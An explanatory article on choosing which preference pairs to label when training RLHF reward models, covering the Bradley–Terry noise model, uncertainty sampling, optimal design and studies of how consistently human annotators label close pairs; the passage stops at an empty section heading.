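# Active selection of preference comparisons and unreliable human labels on near-ties

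## Preference labels, reward gaps and the noise the Bradley–Terry model assumes

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would judge the response to be. Developers fit reward models to human choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human choices cost money, so researchers have devised rules for selecting the most useful pairs to show annotators. Many of these rules favour near-ties, pairs whose two responses have almost the same reward. People also disagree most on near-ties, with one another and with their own earlier answers. Whether these labels are worth buying depends on how much of that disagreement the standard statistical model of choice already allows for.

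### One label and its price

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example of a single preference label in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the training data record only that it won, not by how much. Some annotation interfaces collect finer ratings, such as a position on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. According to a 2025 textbook with the same title as the survey, developers still reduce these ratings to a binary signal for training. An eight-point scale also has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees a tie must still pick a side.

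According to the textbook, one human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of a human preference at $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it paid for. Their own synthetic pairs, judged by an AI model instead of a person, cost one to two cents each. When they spent the same amount on each kind of data, models trained on the synthetic pairs did at least as well as models trained on human ones at every budget they tested, from $100 to $1,000.

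Human labels cost so much more than AI feedback that they need some other justification. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias. Averaging over many labels reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that an AI judge repeats on every pair. Some labels also need an expert. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) mentions medical assistance, where each comparison may take specialist knowledge and careful thought.

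There are far more possible pairs than a team can afford to label. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) write in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* that developers usually sample up to a few dozen responses to each prompt and pick two of them at random. Twelve responses make 66 pairs, so 10,000 prompts with twelve responses each make 660,000 pairs. Labelling them all at $1.30 a pair would cost $858,000. A team with $43,000 can label one pair in twenty, and it can choose those pairs at random or by another method.

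### From reward gaps to probabilities

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The reward gap of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two responses, Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams, gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first response as

p = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at Δ = 0. The formula depends only on the reward gap Δ, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probability of each label unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model is still widely used. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with the Bradley–Terry objective alone, and the best outperformed all other open reward models at the time on seven benchmarks.

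Four gaps will serve as a running example.

| Reward gap Δ | First response preferred (p) | Two independent answers agree | Variance of the answer, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 50.5% | 0.248 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79.0% | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.018 |

The agreement column follows from the preference column. Two annotators agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². At a gap of 0.2, they agree barely more often than they would by guessing at random.

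Nobody can estimate a separate reward for every response from such data. A public chatbot leaderboard can score its entrants one by one, because it has about 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. In reward modelling, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out, each response typically appears in one comparison only. The fit therefore has to share evidence between pairs, and it does so through features. A feature vector φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing a prompt and response, commonly taken from the last internal layer of a language model. For the model LLaMA 7B the list has 4,096 entries. A linear reward gives each entry a weight, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where θ holds the weights. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives the feature difference z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂), and the reward gap becomes

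Δ = zᵀθ.

Learning the reward now means estimating θ. Let y = 1 if the annotator chose the first response and y = 0 otherwise. The maximum-likelihood fit is the θ under which the recorded answers were most probable, the one that maximises

Σ [ y log σ(zᵀθ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(zᵀθ)) ]

over all labelled pairs. This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. At the maximum the sum of (y − p)z over all pairs equals zero, apart from a small correction if the fit includes a penalty on large weights. Each label thus pulls θ along its own z, with a force equal to the distance between the answer and the predicted probability. At a gap of 4 the likely answer pulls with a force of 0.018 and the unlikely one with 0.982 the other way. At a gap of 0.2 the two forces are 0.45 and 0.55, so every near-tie label gives a substantial tug whichever way it falls.

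Much of the theory of pair selection uses the linear model, which treats features as fixed. In practice, reward models are neural networks, and training usually changes their features as well as the final weights. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how well the linear model approximates deep networks.

### How much one label narrows the estimate

Fisher information measures how much a label should sharpen the estimate of θ. For a set of pairs under the Bradley–Terry model it is the matrix

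H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p), shown in the last column of the table, is the variance of a yes-or-no answer. The factor zzᵀ is a matrix that carries information only along the direction of z, and the amount grows with the magnitude of z. If two responses differ only in length, a label on them can improve only the estimate of the weight on length.

The formula comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. Differentiating the pull (y − p)z once more with respect to θ gives −p(1 − p)zzᵀ, because the slope of the logistic function at any point is p(1 − p). The result doesn't depend on the answer y, so anyone with a provisional value of θ can calculate how informative a pair will be before obtaining its label, which makes selection possible. Scheid and colleagues leave out the p(1 − p) weight, so their matrix doesn't depend on θ and they can choose the whole set of pairs in advance.

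With many labels, the error in the fitted θ is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹, and the standard error of the estimated gap on a pair is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Zhao and Jun use a multiple of this standard error as the half-width of their confidence intervals. In a simple case with one feature, z = 1 and a true gap of 0.2, a hundred labels give H = 24.8 and a standard error of 0.20. This is as large as the gap, so it is still unclear which response is better. Ten thousand labels reduce the standard error to 0.02, which is small enough to identify the better response, but annotators will still choose the worse one 45% of the time.

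More labels reduce uncertainty about θ but not the randomness in the next answer, which depends on the annotators and the pair. Either can lead a reward model to predict a probability near 50%. The model may have too little data on the features involved, or ample data may show that the two responses are about equally good. The prediction alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### The noise scale

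The Bradley–Terry formula is compatible with more than one explanation of why people's answers vary. Sun and colleagues describe one in which each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's true reward and picks the response with the higher total. This gives the Bradley–Terry probability if the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, independently for every pair. Each annotator's answer is fixed, and the only randomness is in which annotator is asked.

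A second account places the randomness within each person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the size of the reward gap, with random fluctuations along the way. The person answers when the evidence reaches one of two barriers, at heights a and −a. The first option wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2aΔ)), where Δ is its reward minus the second option's. A cautious person has high barriers, and so answers slowly and consistently. Without the response times, this too is a Bradley–Terry model, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also notes. Only the second account allows an annotator to change their answer when asked the same question again, so data with one label per pair cannot distinguish it from the first.

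In either account, the amount of randomness is separate from the reward gap. The choice probability can be written as σ(Δ/s), where s is the noise scale. In the diffusion model, s = 1/(2a). The standard Bradley–Terry model sets s = 1 for all pairs, which is only a choice of units if s really is the same everywhere, because doubling every reward and s leaves each probability unchanged. Choices therefore determine only Δ/s, and the fit returns θ/s. Economists' choice models have the same property. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a statistical software manual, explains that the coefficients express effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors. A fitted gap of 2 means twice the noise scale, and a pair is a near-tie when its gap is small relative to that scale.

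The choice of units matters if the noise scale s differs between pairs, because the same θ applies to every pair and rescaling it cannot correct for noise that is larger on some pairs than on others. Liu and colleagues describe a common relaxation that gives each annotator a reliability factor β, the inverse of s, so that the probability becomes σ(βΔ). They find even this restrictive, because the same person may be reliable on one kind of prompt and much less reliable on another. Some newer models therefore let β vary with the type of context.

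### Expected noise and excess noise

On a pair with a reward gap of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1 predicts that 45% of annotators will choose the worse response, so a nearly even split on such pairs is consistent with the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point in general terms when it describes Bradley–Terry as a model of how a noisy labeller generates answers. Frequent disagreement on near-ties therefore does not refute the model. Evidence against it would have to show excess noise, meaning more randomness than the model predicts at that reward gap.

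Suppose the noise scale were 2 for some group of difficult pairs and 1 elsewhere. At a gap of 1, the better response would win 62.2% of the time instead of 73.1%. At a gap of 0.2, it would win 52.5% of the time instead of 55.0%. At a gap of zero, nothing would change, because a binary answer cannot be more random than a coin toss. This extra noise is therefore hardest to detect on the pairs where labelers disagree most. A conventional significance test with 80% power would need about 140 independent answers to detect the change on the pair with a gap of 1, and about 3,000 on the pair with a gap of 0.2.

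Another obstacle is that nobody observes the true gap. A preference rate of 62.2% on a single pair fits a gap of 1 with s = 2 and a gap of 0.5 with s = 1 equally well. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs evidence about the gap beyond the choices on that pair.

Because reward gaps add up, comparing several pairs of responses can show whether the noise scale differs between pairs. Suppose response A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and B's exceeds C's by 1, so A's exceeds C's by 2. If the noise scale is 1 for every pair, annotators prefer A to B and B to C 73.1% of the time, and A to C 88.1% of the time. If the noise scale is 2 for only the two closer pairs, their rates fall to 62.2% while the rate for A over C stays at 88.1%. No set of rewards with a single noise scale fits all three rates. A reward model that assumes a noise scale of 1 and is fitted only to the closer pairs would estimate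 the gap between A and C as 1, half its true size, and predict that annotators prefer A to C 73.1% of the time.

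## Why selection rules choose near-ties

A selection rule gives each unlabelled pair a score and sends the pair with the highest score to an annotator. A rule can favour near-ties only if its score depends on the predicted reward gap. Several well-known rules use only the pair's feature difference z, others use only the gap, and some combine the two.

Three pairs illustrate the differences. Suppose the reward depends on two features, accuracy and clarity, each with a weight of √2 (about 1.41).

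| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in clarity | Reward gap Δ | Length of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trade-off | 0.77 | −0.63 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clear | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |

The two responses in the near-duplicate pair are almost the same. In the trade-off pair, the first response is much more accurate but much harder to follow, and these differences nearly cancel. Both are near-ties with a gap of 0.2, so 55% of annotators prefer the first response. In the clear pair, the first response is better on both features, and 88% of annotators prefer it.

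### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose label the current model predicts least confidently. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) lists three ways to measure this. If p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first response, they are:

- least-confidence sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest value of max(p, 1 − p), the probability of the likelier answer;
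- margin sampling, which picks the smallest |2p − 1|, the difference between the probabilities of the two answers;
- entropy sampling, which picks the largest −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the average information in the answer, measured in bits.

A preference label has two possible values, so these three scores depend only on how far p is from one half, and they all rank the pairs identically. The variance p(1 − p) gives the same ranking. In a linear reward model, they all choose the pair with the smallest |zᵀθ̂|, where θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights. The three scores can disagree when a label has three or more possible values.

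| Reward gap Δ | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Variance p(1 − p) | Share of draws in proportion to p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.993 | 0.2475 | 43.7% |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.840 | 0.197 | 34.7% |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.527 | 0.105 | 18.5% |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.018 | 3.1% |

Given these four pairs, uncertainty sampling always picks the one with a gap of 0.2, no matter how many labels the team already has. More labels make the estimate of the gap more precise, but the entropy of the next answer stays at 0.993 bits.

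A milder version draws pairs at random with probabilities that increase with the score, as in the last column. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, use it to find the best language model for each kind of prompt. They reason that a few comparisons are enough to show that one model wins 90% of the time, so the budget should go to match-ups close to 50%. At a 90% win rate, a majority of three answers identifies the better model 97% of the time. At a 55% win rate, reaching 95% takes about 270 answers. The variances at these two win rates, 0.09 and 0.2475, differ by less than a factor of three, so the draws favour near-ties much less than they would if they were proportional to the number of answers needed. Roy and colleagues also begin with a phase of uniform draws and keep predicted win rates away from 0 and 1,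 so that no pair drops out completely.

Uncertainty sampling selects items whose labels are hard to predict, on the assumption that those labels are informative. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* notes that these items are also more likely to be labeled wrongly, so selecting them collects more errors.

### Ensemble variance

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see whether their predictions agree. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, follow a 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. They train the same network several times on the same labels, from different random starting values, and use each trained network to compare pairs of short recordings of simulated behaviour. If a fraction q of the networks give the first recording the higher reward, the pair's score is q(1 − q). The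 pair with the highest score goes to the annotator.

The formula has the same form as the variance of a label, but q is the fraction of models that prefer a response, while p is the fraction of annotators who do. If ten models all estimate a gap of 0.2, each predicts a 55–45 split among annotators, but all ten rank the same response higher. The ensemble variance is therefore zero, even though the entropy of the predicted label is close to its maximum.

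We can apply the rule to the three pairs by assuming that the models' estimates of θ scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The predicted gaps on a pair then have a standard deviation equal to the length of z. On the trade-off pair, the gaps have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, so 58% of models rank the first response higher and the score is 0.244. On the near-duplicate pair, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.2, so 84% rank the first response higher and the score is 0.133. The clear pair scores 0.022.

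Ensemble variance favours near-ties only while their order is still in doubt. This holds if the spread among the networks' predictions fairly measures the uncertainty that remains given the data, but networks that differ only in their starting values may make predictions that are too similar. In their simulated control tasks, Shin and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement did better than the alternatives they tried, including mutual information.

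### Designs that leave out the reward gap

Optimal design is a branch of statistics that studies how to divide a fixed number of measurements. Applied to preferences, it assigns each pair a share of the labels. Let V be the sum of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, which is the Fisher information matrix without its p(1 − p) weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z in the pool. If every label is equally noisy, zᵀV⁻¹z is proportional to the variance of the estimated gap on a pair. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which shrinks the volume of the confidence region for θ.

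The two aims lead to the same design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this in 1960 for single feature vectors, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to lists of responses that annotators rank, including pairs. With d features and n labels, the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z under the best design is d/n.

Mukherjee and colleagues give an example of what a D-optimal design gains over random choice. All but one of the questions in a pool compare the same two features, and the other question involves a third. If the pool holds 1,000 questions, random choice gives that question one label in a thousand on average, which reveals almost nothing about the third feature. A D-optimal design gives it half of the labels.

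Neither V nor the rule for choosing the shares involves θ or any label, so the reward gap does not affect which pairs are chosen. If V starts as the identity matrix, adding a pair raises the natural logarithm of the determinant by ln(1 + ‖z‖²), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The increase is 0.039 for the near-duplicate pair and 0.693 for each of the trade-off and clear pairs. These designs therefore avoid near-duplicates but treat a trade-off and a clear pair of the same length equally. Scheid and colleagues give the example of two optimal responses that lie close together in feature space. Comparing them has little value, and the annotator's time is better spent on a response that lies elsewhere.

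In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) choose the prompt and pair with the largest √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H weights each past label by p(1 − p). The rule doesn't weight the candidate by its own gap. If anything, the weights in H work against near-ties. A past label on a near-tie adds more to H than one on a clear pair with z of the same length, so the uncertainty shrinks faster and the rule moves to other pairs sooner.

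Das and colleagues' proof that random selection can fail involves no near-ties. All but one of the N prompts have the same feature difference, and the remaining prompt's difference points in another direction. Every pair has the same large gap, ln(N − 1). With 1,000 prompts the gap is 6.9, and 99.9% of annotators prefer the better response. A team that labels 50 prompts at random will probably miss the odd one, and the fitted reward will then put its two responses in the wrong order. Their bound gives this failure a probability of at least 90%. Active selection helps here because it chooses feature differences that the data don't yet cover, and each label it collects is almost certain to be correct.

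### D-optimal design with reward weights

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply D-optimal design to the full information matrix H, weights included. They point out that earlier designs without the weights have no guarantee of being optimal under the Bradley–Terry model. The cost is that p depends on the unknown θ, so the selection has to proceed in steps:

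1. Fit θ̂ to the labels collected so far.
2. For each candidate, compute the determinant of H + p(1 − p)zzᵀ, using θ̂ to predict p.
3. Send the pair with the largest determinant to an annotator.
4. Add the answer to the data and repeat.

Nobody needs to compute a new determinant for every candidate. By a standard identity, the determinant of H + p(1 − p)zzᵀ equals the determinant of H times 1 + p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z. The gain in its logarithm is therefore

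log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z),

which becomes log(1 + p(1 − p)‖z‖²) if H is the identity matrix. The trade-off pair gains log(1 + 0.2475 × 1) = 0.221. The other scores follow in the same way.

| Pair | Entropy (bits) | Ensemble variance | Gain without reward weights | Gain with reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.993 | 0.133 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Trade-off | 0.993 | 0.244 | 0.693 | 0.221 |
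| Clear | 0.527 | 0.022 | 0.693 | 0.100 |

Entropy sampling does not distinguish the near-duplicate pair from the trade-off pair, although the trade-off pair's gain is over twenty times as large. The unweighted design does not distinguish the trade-off pair from the clear pair. Weighted D-optimal design distinguishes all three and selects the trade-off pair. It also ranks the clear pair well above the near-duplicate, so a small gap alone is not enough for a high score.

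The length of z often matters more than the gap. Raising the gap from 0.2 to 2 reduces p(1 − p) by a factor of 2.4, whereas shortening z from 1 to 0.2 reduces ‖z‖² by a factor of 25. A clear pair with a gap of 2 would score the same as the trade-off pair if its z were 1.54 times as long. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same kind of score to the last layer of a reward model and describes the two factors as complementary, because spread in the feature space improves the regression and variance in the answers keeps the comparisons from being trivial.

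The rule also stops returning to the same near-tie. Each label on the trade-off pair adds information in that pair's direction, so the next label on it is less valuable. In the example, if the model already predicts the right probabilities, the first six labels go to the trade-off pair and the seventh goes to the clear pair, whereas entropy sampling would keep choosing the trade-off pair. Liu and colleagues give a related reason for preferring the determinant. Entropy measures uncertainty about one prediction at a time, but if the data carry little information about some direction of θ, the reward model may rank responses wrongly wherever that direction matters.

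### Clear pairs and the size of θ

Near-ties carry little information about one aspect of θ, its overall size. Multiply every weight by the same number c. Each gap Δ becomes cΔ, so the log-odds of the annotator's answer change by Δ for each unit of c. The Fisher information that one label carries about c, at c = 1, is therefore

Δ² p(1 − p).

For gaps of 0.2, 1, 2 and 4, this comes to 0.010, 0.197, 0.420 and 0.283. It is small for near-ties because changing c hardly moves their probabilities, and it falls again for very large gaps because the answer is nearly certain whatever c is. To find the peak, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to Δ. The derivative of log Δ² is 2/Δ, and that of log p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p. They cancel when

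2/Δ = 2p − 1,

which has its solution near Δ = 2.4. At that gap about 92% of annotators prefer the better response, and one label carries an information of 0.439. A team would need about 44 labels at a gap of 0.2 to learn as much about the size of θ.

The size of θ determines how confident the reward model's predictions are. Doubling θ leaves the order within every pair unchanged but raises the predicted preference on the clear pair from 88% to 98%. The size of θ also affects which pairs are selected, because the p(1 − p) weights depend on it. Labels on exact ties don't help estimate it, because a reward gap of zero stays zero however θ is scaled.

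This is why a good design includes both small and large gaps. In the trade-off pair, z is almost at right angles to θ, so the label helps estimate the ratio between the weights of accuracy and clarity. In the clear pair, z is parallel to θ, so the label helps estimate the weights' overall size. If either kind of information is missing, the determinant of H is close to zero. With a single feature, there is no ratio to estimate, every near-tie is a near-duplicate, and the most informative pair has a gap of 2.4.

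### Zhao and Jun's argument for near-ties

G- and D-optimal designs are chosen to estimate θ accurately. In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (also titled *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*), Zhao and Jun (2026) instead aim for a fitted reward that, with high probability, puts the better response first in every pair in the pool. The position of a confidence interval then matters as well as its width. If the interval for the reward gap between two responses runs from 1 to 5, it is wide but their order is settled, whereas an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 is narrow but leaves the order open because it contains zero. A G-optimal design would label the first pair next, while Zhao and Jun would label the second.

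Their design follows from a simple requirement. The fitted reward orders a pair correctly if the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself. With high probability the error is at most a constant times the standard error √(zᵀH⁻¹z), so the design chooses the shares of labels that minimise the largest value of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ|

over the pool. Compared with a G-optimal design, the crucial new element is the denominator. A pair with a gap of 0.2 needs a standard error ten times smaller than a pair with a gap of 2, and so a hundred times as much information along its z. That information doesn't have to come from the near-tie itself, as other pairs with similar feature differences can supply it.

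Since the denominator contains the unknown θ, the algorithm works in rounds, starting with a G-optimal warm-up to get a first estimate of θ. In each later round, it halves a precision target, collects enough labels to estimate the remaining gaps to within that target, and drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds it, so near-ties stay in the longest. At the end, annotators label the whole selected collection again, because the confidence bound holds only if the answers used in the fit did not influence the choice of pairs.

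The number of labels this takes grows with the square of the minimised ratio, plus additional labels for the warm-up. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with the same guarantee needs a number of labels at least proportional to that squared ratio. The two bounds differ greatly if the pool contains very clear pairs, so "nearly optimal" applies best to pools with moderate gaps.

They also offer a greedy rule that avoids the optimisation. It picks the pair with the largest value of

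D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|,

where D(z) is the half-width of the confidence interval. The score is positive only if the interval contains zero, and it measures how much the interval must still shrink to exclude it. If D(z) is two standard errors and H is the identity matrix, the near-duplicate pair scores 0.2, the trade-off pair 1.8 and the clear pair 0. Like weighted D-optimal design, the greedy rule picks the trade-off pair. Subtracting |zᵀθ̂| draws it towards near-ties, as in uncertainty sampling, and D(z) keeps it away from near-duplicates.

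The main theoretical example has d pairs, each with its own feature. All the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The number of labels needed to settle a pair's order is about one over its squared gap, up to constants and logarithms, so the last pair needs about 1/ε² labels and the others about one each. The width-based rule of Das and colleagues spreads its labels almost evenly and keeps labelling all d pairs until the hardest one is settled, which takes about d/ε² labels. With ε = 0.2, the near-tie gets about 79 labels for every 100 on each other pair. The greedy rule stops labelling each pair once its order is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/ε² labels. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.2, the two expressions come to 2,500 and 125.

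How much this saving matters depends on whether anyone needs the order of the last pair, since getting it wrong loses only ε in reward. Scheid and colleagues judge a design by the reward lost when choosing the response that the fitted model scores highest, partly because gaps can be arbitrarily close to zero. By that standard, a team that tolerates a loss of 0.2 could leave the near-tie unlabelled and stop after about d labels. Zhao and Jun object that this measure covers only the top response on the worst prompt. A reward model can identify the best of three responses and still confuse the second with the third. Their argument for near-ties is therefore strongest where the fine ordering matters. They also assume that the 1/ε² answers on a near-tie are independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model.

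### Tests on simulated and recorded labels

Zhao and Jun compared their algorithms with five baselines: random selection, uncertainty sampling, the width-based rule of Das and colleagues, D-optimal design, and selective sampling. Selective sampling goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence bound falls below a threshold.

A simulation tested the new algorithm, which works in rounds, on a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty easy pairs had a z of length 1, with gaps between 0.61 and 1 and directions spread over the feature space. Forty hard pairs had a z of length 0.15 and gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09, and they all differed in the same direction apart from their component along θ. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the new algorithm had a higher percentage of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its uncertainty than every baseline, averaged over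 50 runs.

Uncertainty sampling did far worse than all the other methods. It mostly chose the hard pairs, which are near-duplicates, so its labels gave little information about most directions of θ. In this pool, a label on an easy pair carries 35 to 40 times as much information as a label on a hard one.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A frozen language model, Gemma 2, supplied the features, and training changed only the linear weights. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averages over 50 random train-test splits. Training on the pairs chosen by the greedy rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than training on those chosen by any baseline. The greedy rule also did best on a cleaned version of the UltraFeedback dataset, but on a third dataset, Nectar, uncertainty sampling matched it in the later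 stages.

On the Anthropic data, D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Zhao and Jun attribute this to the baseline not using the labels it collects. But their formula for it includes p(1 − p) weights computed from the current estimate of θ, which depends on the labels. It is therefore unclear whether the result is evidence against weighted D-optimal design or only against the unweighted kind.

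They also checked whether the fitted rewards choose better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses, the fitted reward picked one, and two larger reward models scored the pick. Under both models, the greedy rule scored higher than all five baselines at three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero. Its lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design. Random selection may be harder to beat when a strong language model generates the candidate pairs during its own training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) notes that pools of such pairs are already rich and relevant, which leaves less for a selection rule to add.

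The Anthropic labels also limit what the accuracy test can show about near-ties. Each pair has one recorded answer, which the experiment reveals when a method selects the pair. Selecting the pair again would return the same answer, so no method could collect the many independent answers that the theory requires for a near-tie. The held-out labels also include near-ties, and even the true θ would correctly predict only 55% of the labels for pairs with a gap of 0.2. Most of the gain in accuracy must therefore come from better predictions on clearer pairs.

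## How consistent human labels are on close pairs

Zhao and Jun assume that answers are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, which may not hold for real annotators. Researchers have measured consistency by asking the same annotator again, by comparing different annotators, and by comparing annotators with a reference label from experts or a consensus. The percentages from these three methods are not interchangeable. For example, if each annotator independently picks the better response 81% of the time, two annotators agree on only about 69% of pairs (0.81² + 0.19²).

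### The same annotator, asked again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct test of how consistently people label close pairs. Participants recruited online saw pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. One answer used stored information about the user and the other did not. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

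| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

Slight preferences were less stable, but the evidence for this is weak. If both kinds of answer were equally stable, a difference of 15 points or more in either direction would still occur about one time in six. The real uncertainty is also larger than the intervals show, because they assume the 75 answers are independent and only ten people gave them. A study would need about 150 repeats of each kind to detect a difference of this size with 80% power.

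If all the randomness lies within the person, the Bradley–Terry model gives repeat rates of 58.6% and 73.9% at gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7. The interval for slight preferences runs from an exact tie to a gap of 1.7, so these labels could be close to coin tosses or fairly reliable.

The scoring also affects the comparison. A repeat counts as consistent only if the participant prefers the same response again, so a switch to "about the same" appears to count as a failure. This alone would lower the rate more for "slightly better" answers, which are one step from "about the same", than for "much better" answers, which are two steps away. Even so, 58.6% is better than guessing. Participants called 18% of pairs "about the same" in the main data, and someone who did this at random and otherwise tossed a coin would prefer the same response again only 41% of the time.

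Few of the pairs were near-duplicates. For each participant, the researchers had a language model screen 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences that the stored information could explain. The slight preferences therefore probably come mostly from trade-off pairs, and the test doesn't show how consistently people judge nearly identical responses.

Experts can be more consistent, at least over a short interval. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to compare pairs of paintings, with ties allowed. Each specialist saw 30 pairs twice, and individual specialists gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. At least ten other items separated the two showings. Ten items take only about four minutes at the specialists' usual pace, so some may have remembered their first answer. The rates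 combine close and clear pairs.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. The differences averaged 35 points and reached 90. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The average does not describe a typical repeat, because the search selected inconsistent cases. Such inconsistencies matter for datasets that derive preferences from separate ratings, since a 35-point shift in one rating can reverse the order of any two responses rated less than 35 points apart.

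### Different annotators on the same pair

Agreement rates in the first RLHF datasets were typically about 60% to 75%. If every pair had the same reward gap, that gap would be between about 1 and 1.8 under the Bradley–Terry model. But real datasets mix close and clear pairs, and the average agreement rate doesn't show how agreement differs between them.

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, keeps the separate answers of four annotators per pair, including the strength of each preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of these pairs. They also analyzed all the original ratings behind HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Those annotators had rated each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers took the difference between the two ratings as the preference and found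 disagreement on 24% of pairs.

Both figures leave out many disagreements on near-ties. Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, so a pair does not count as a disagreement if two annotators call the first response slightly better and two call the second slightly better. The 39% therefore includes only conflicts in which at least one annotator had more than a slight preference, and the share of all pairs with opposing votes is probably higher.

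*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two crowdworkers and two screened experts who labelled each pair in MultiPref. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, which avoided the need for a tie-breaking rule. The groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha also compared MT-Bench's authors with recruited experts on 246 items from that benchmark, a set of human judgements of chatbot answers. They gave different labels on 30.5% of the items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

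Jha describes the 9.2% as a floor, because pairs on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easier. This effect could be large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with two experts and two crowdworkers labeling each pair, both groups are unanimous on 26% of pairs at a gap of 0.2, and they pick opposite winners on 48% of those. At a gap of 2, both are unanimous on 62% of pairs and pick opposite winners on only 3.5% of those. Agreement between two people is weak evidence that a pair is clear, but requiring it in both groups still removes most near-ties.

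Larger panels of experts disagree too. In the painting study, all five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs, and at least four agreed on 65.6%. Zhao and colleagues averaged these rates over five criteria, such as composition and brush technique, so the specialists disagreed even when judging the same criterion.

### The HelpSteer3 audit

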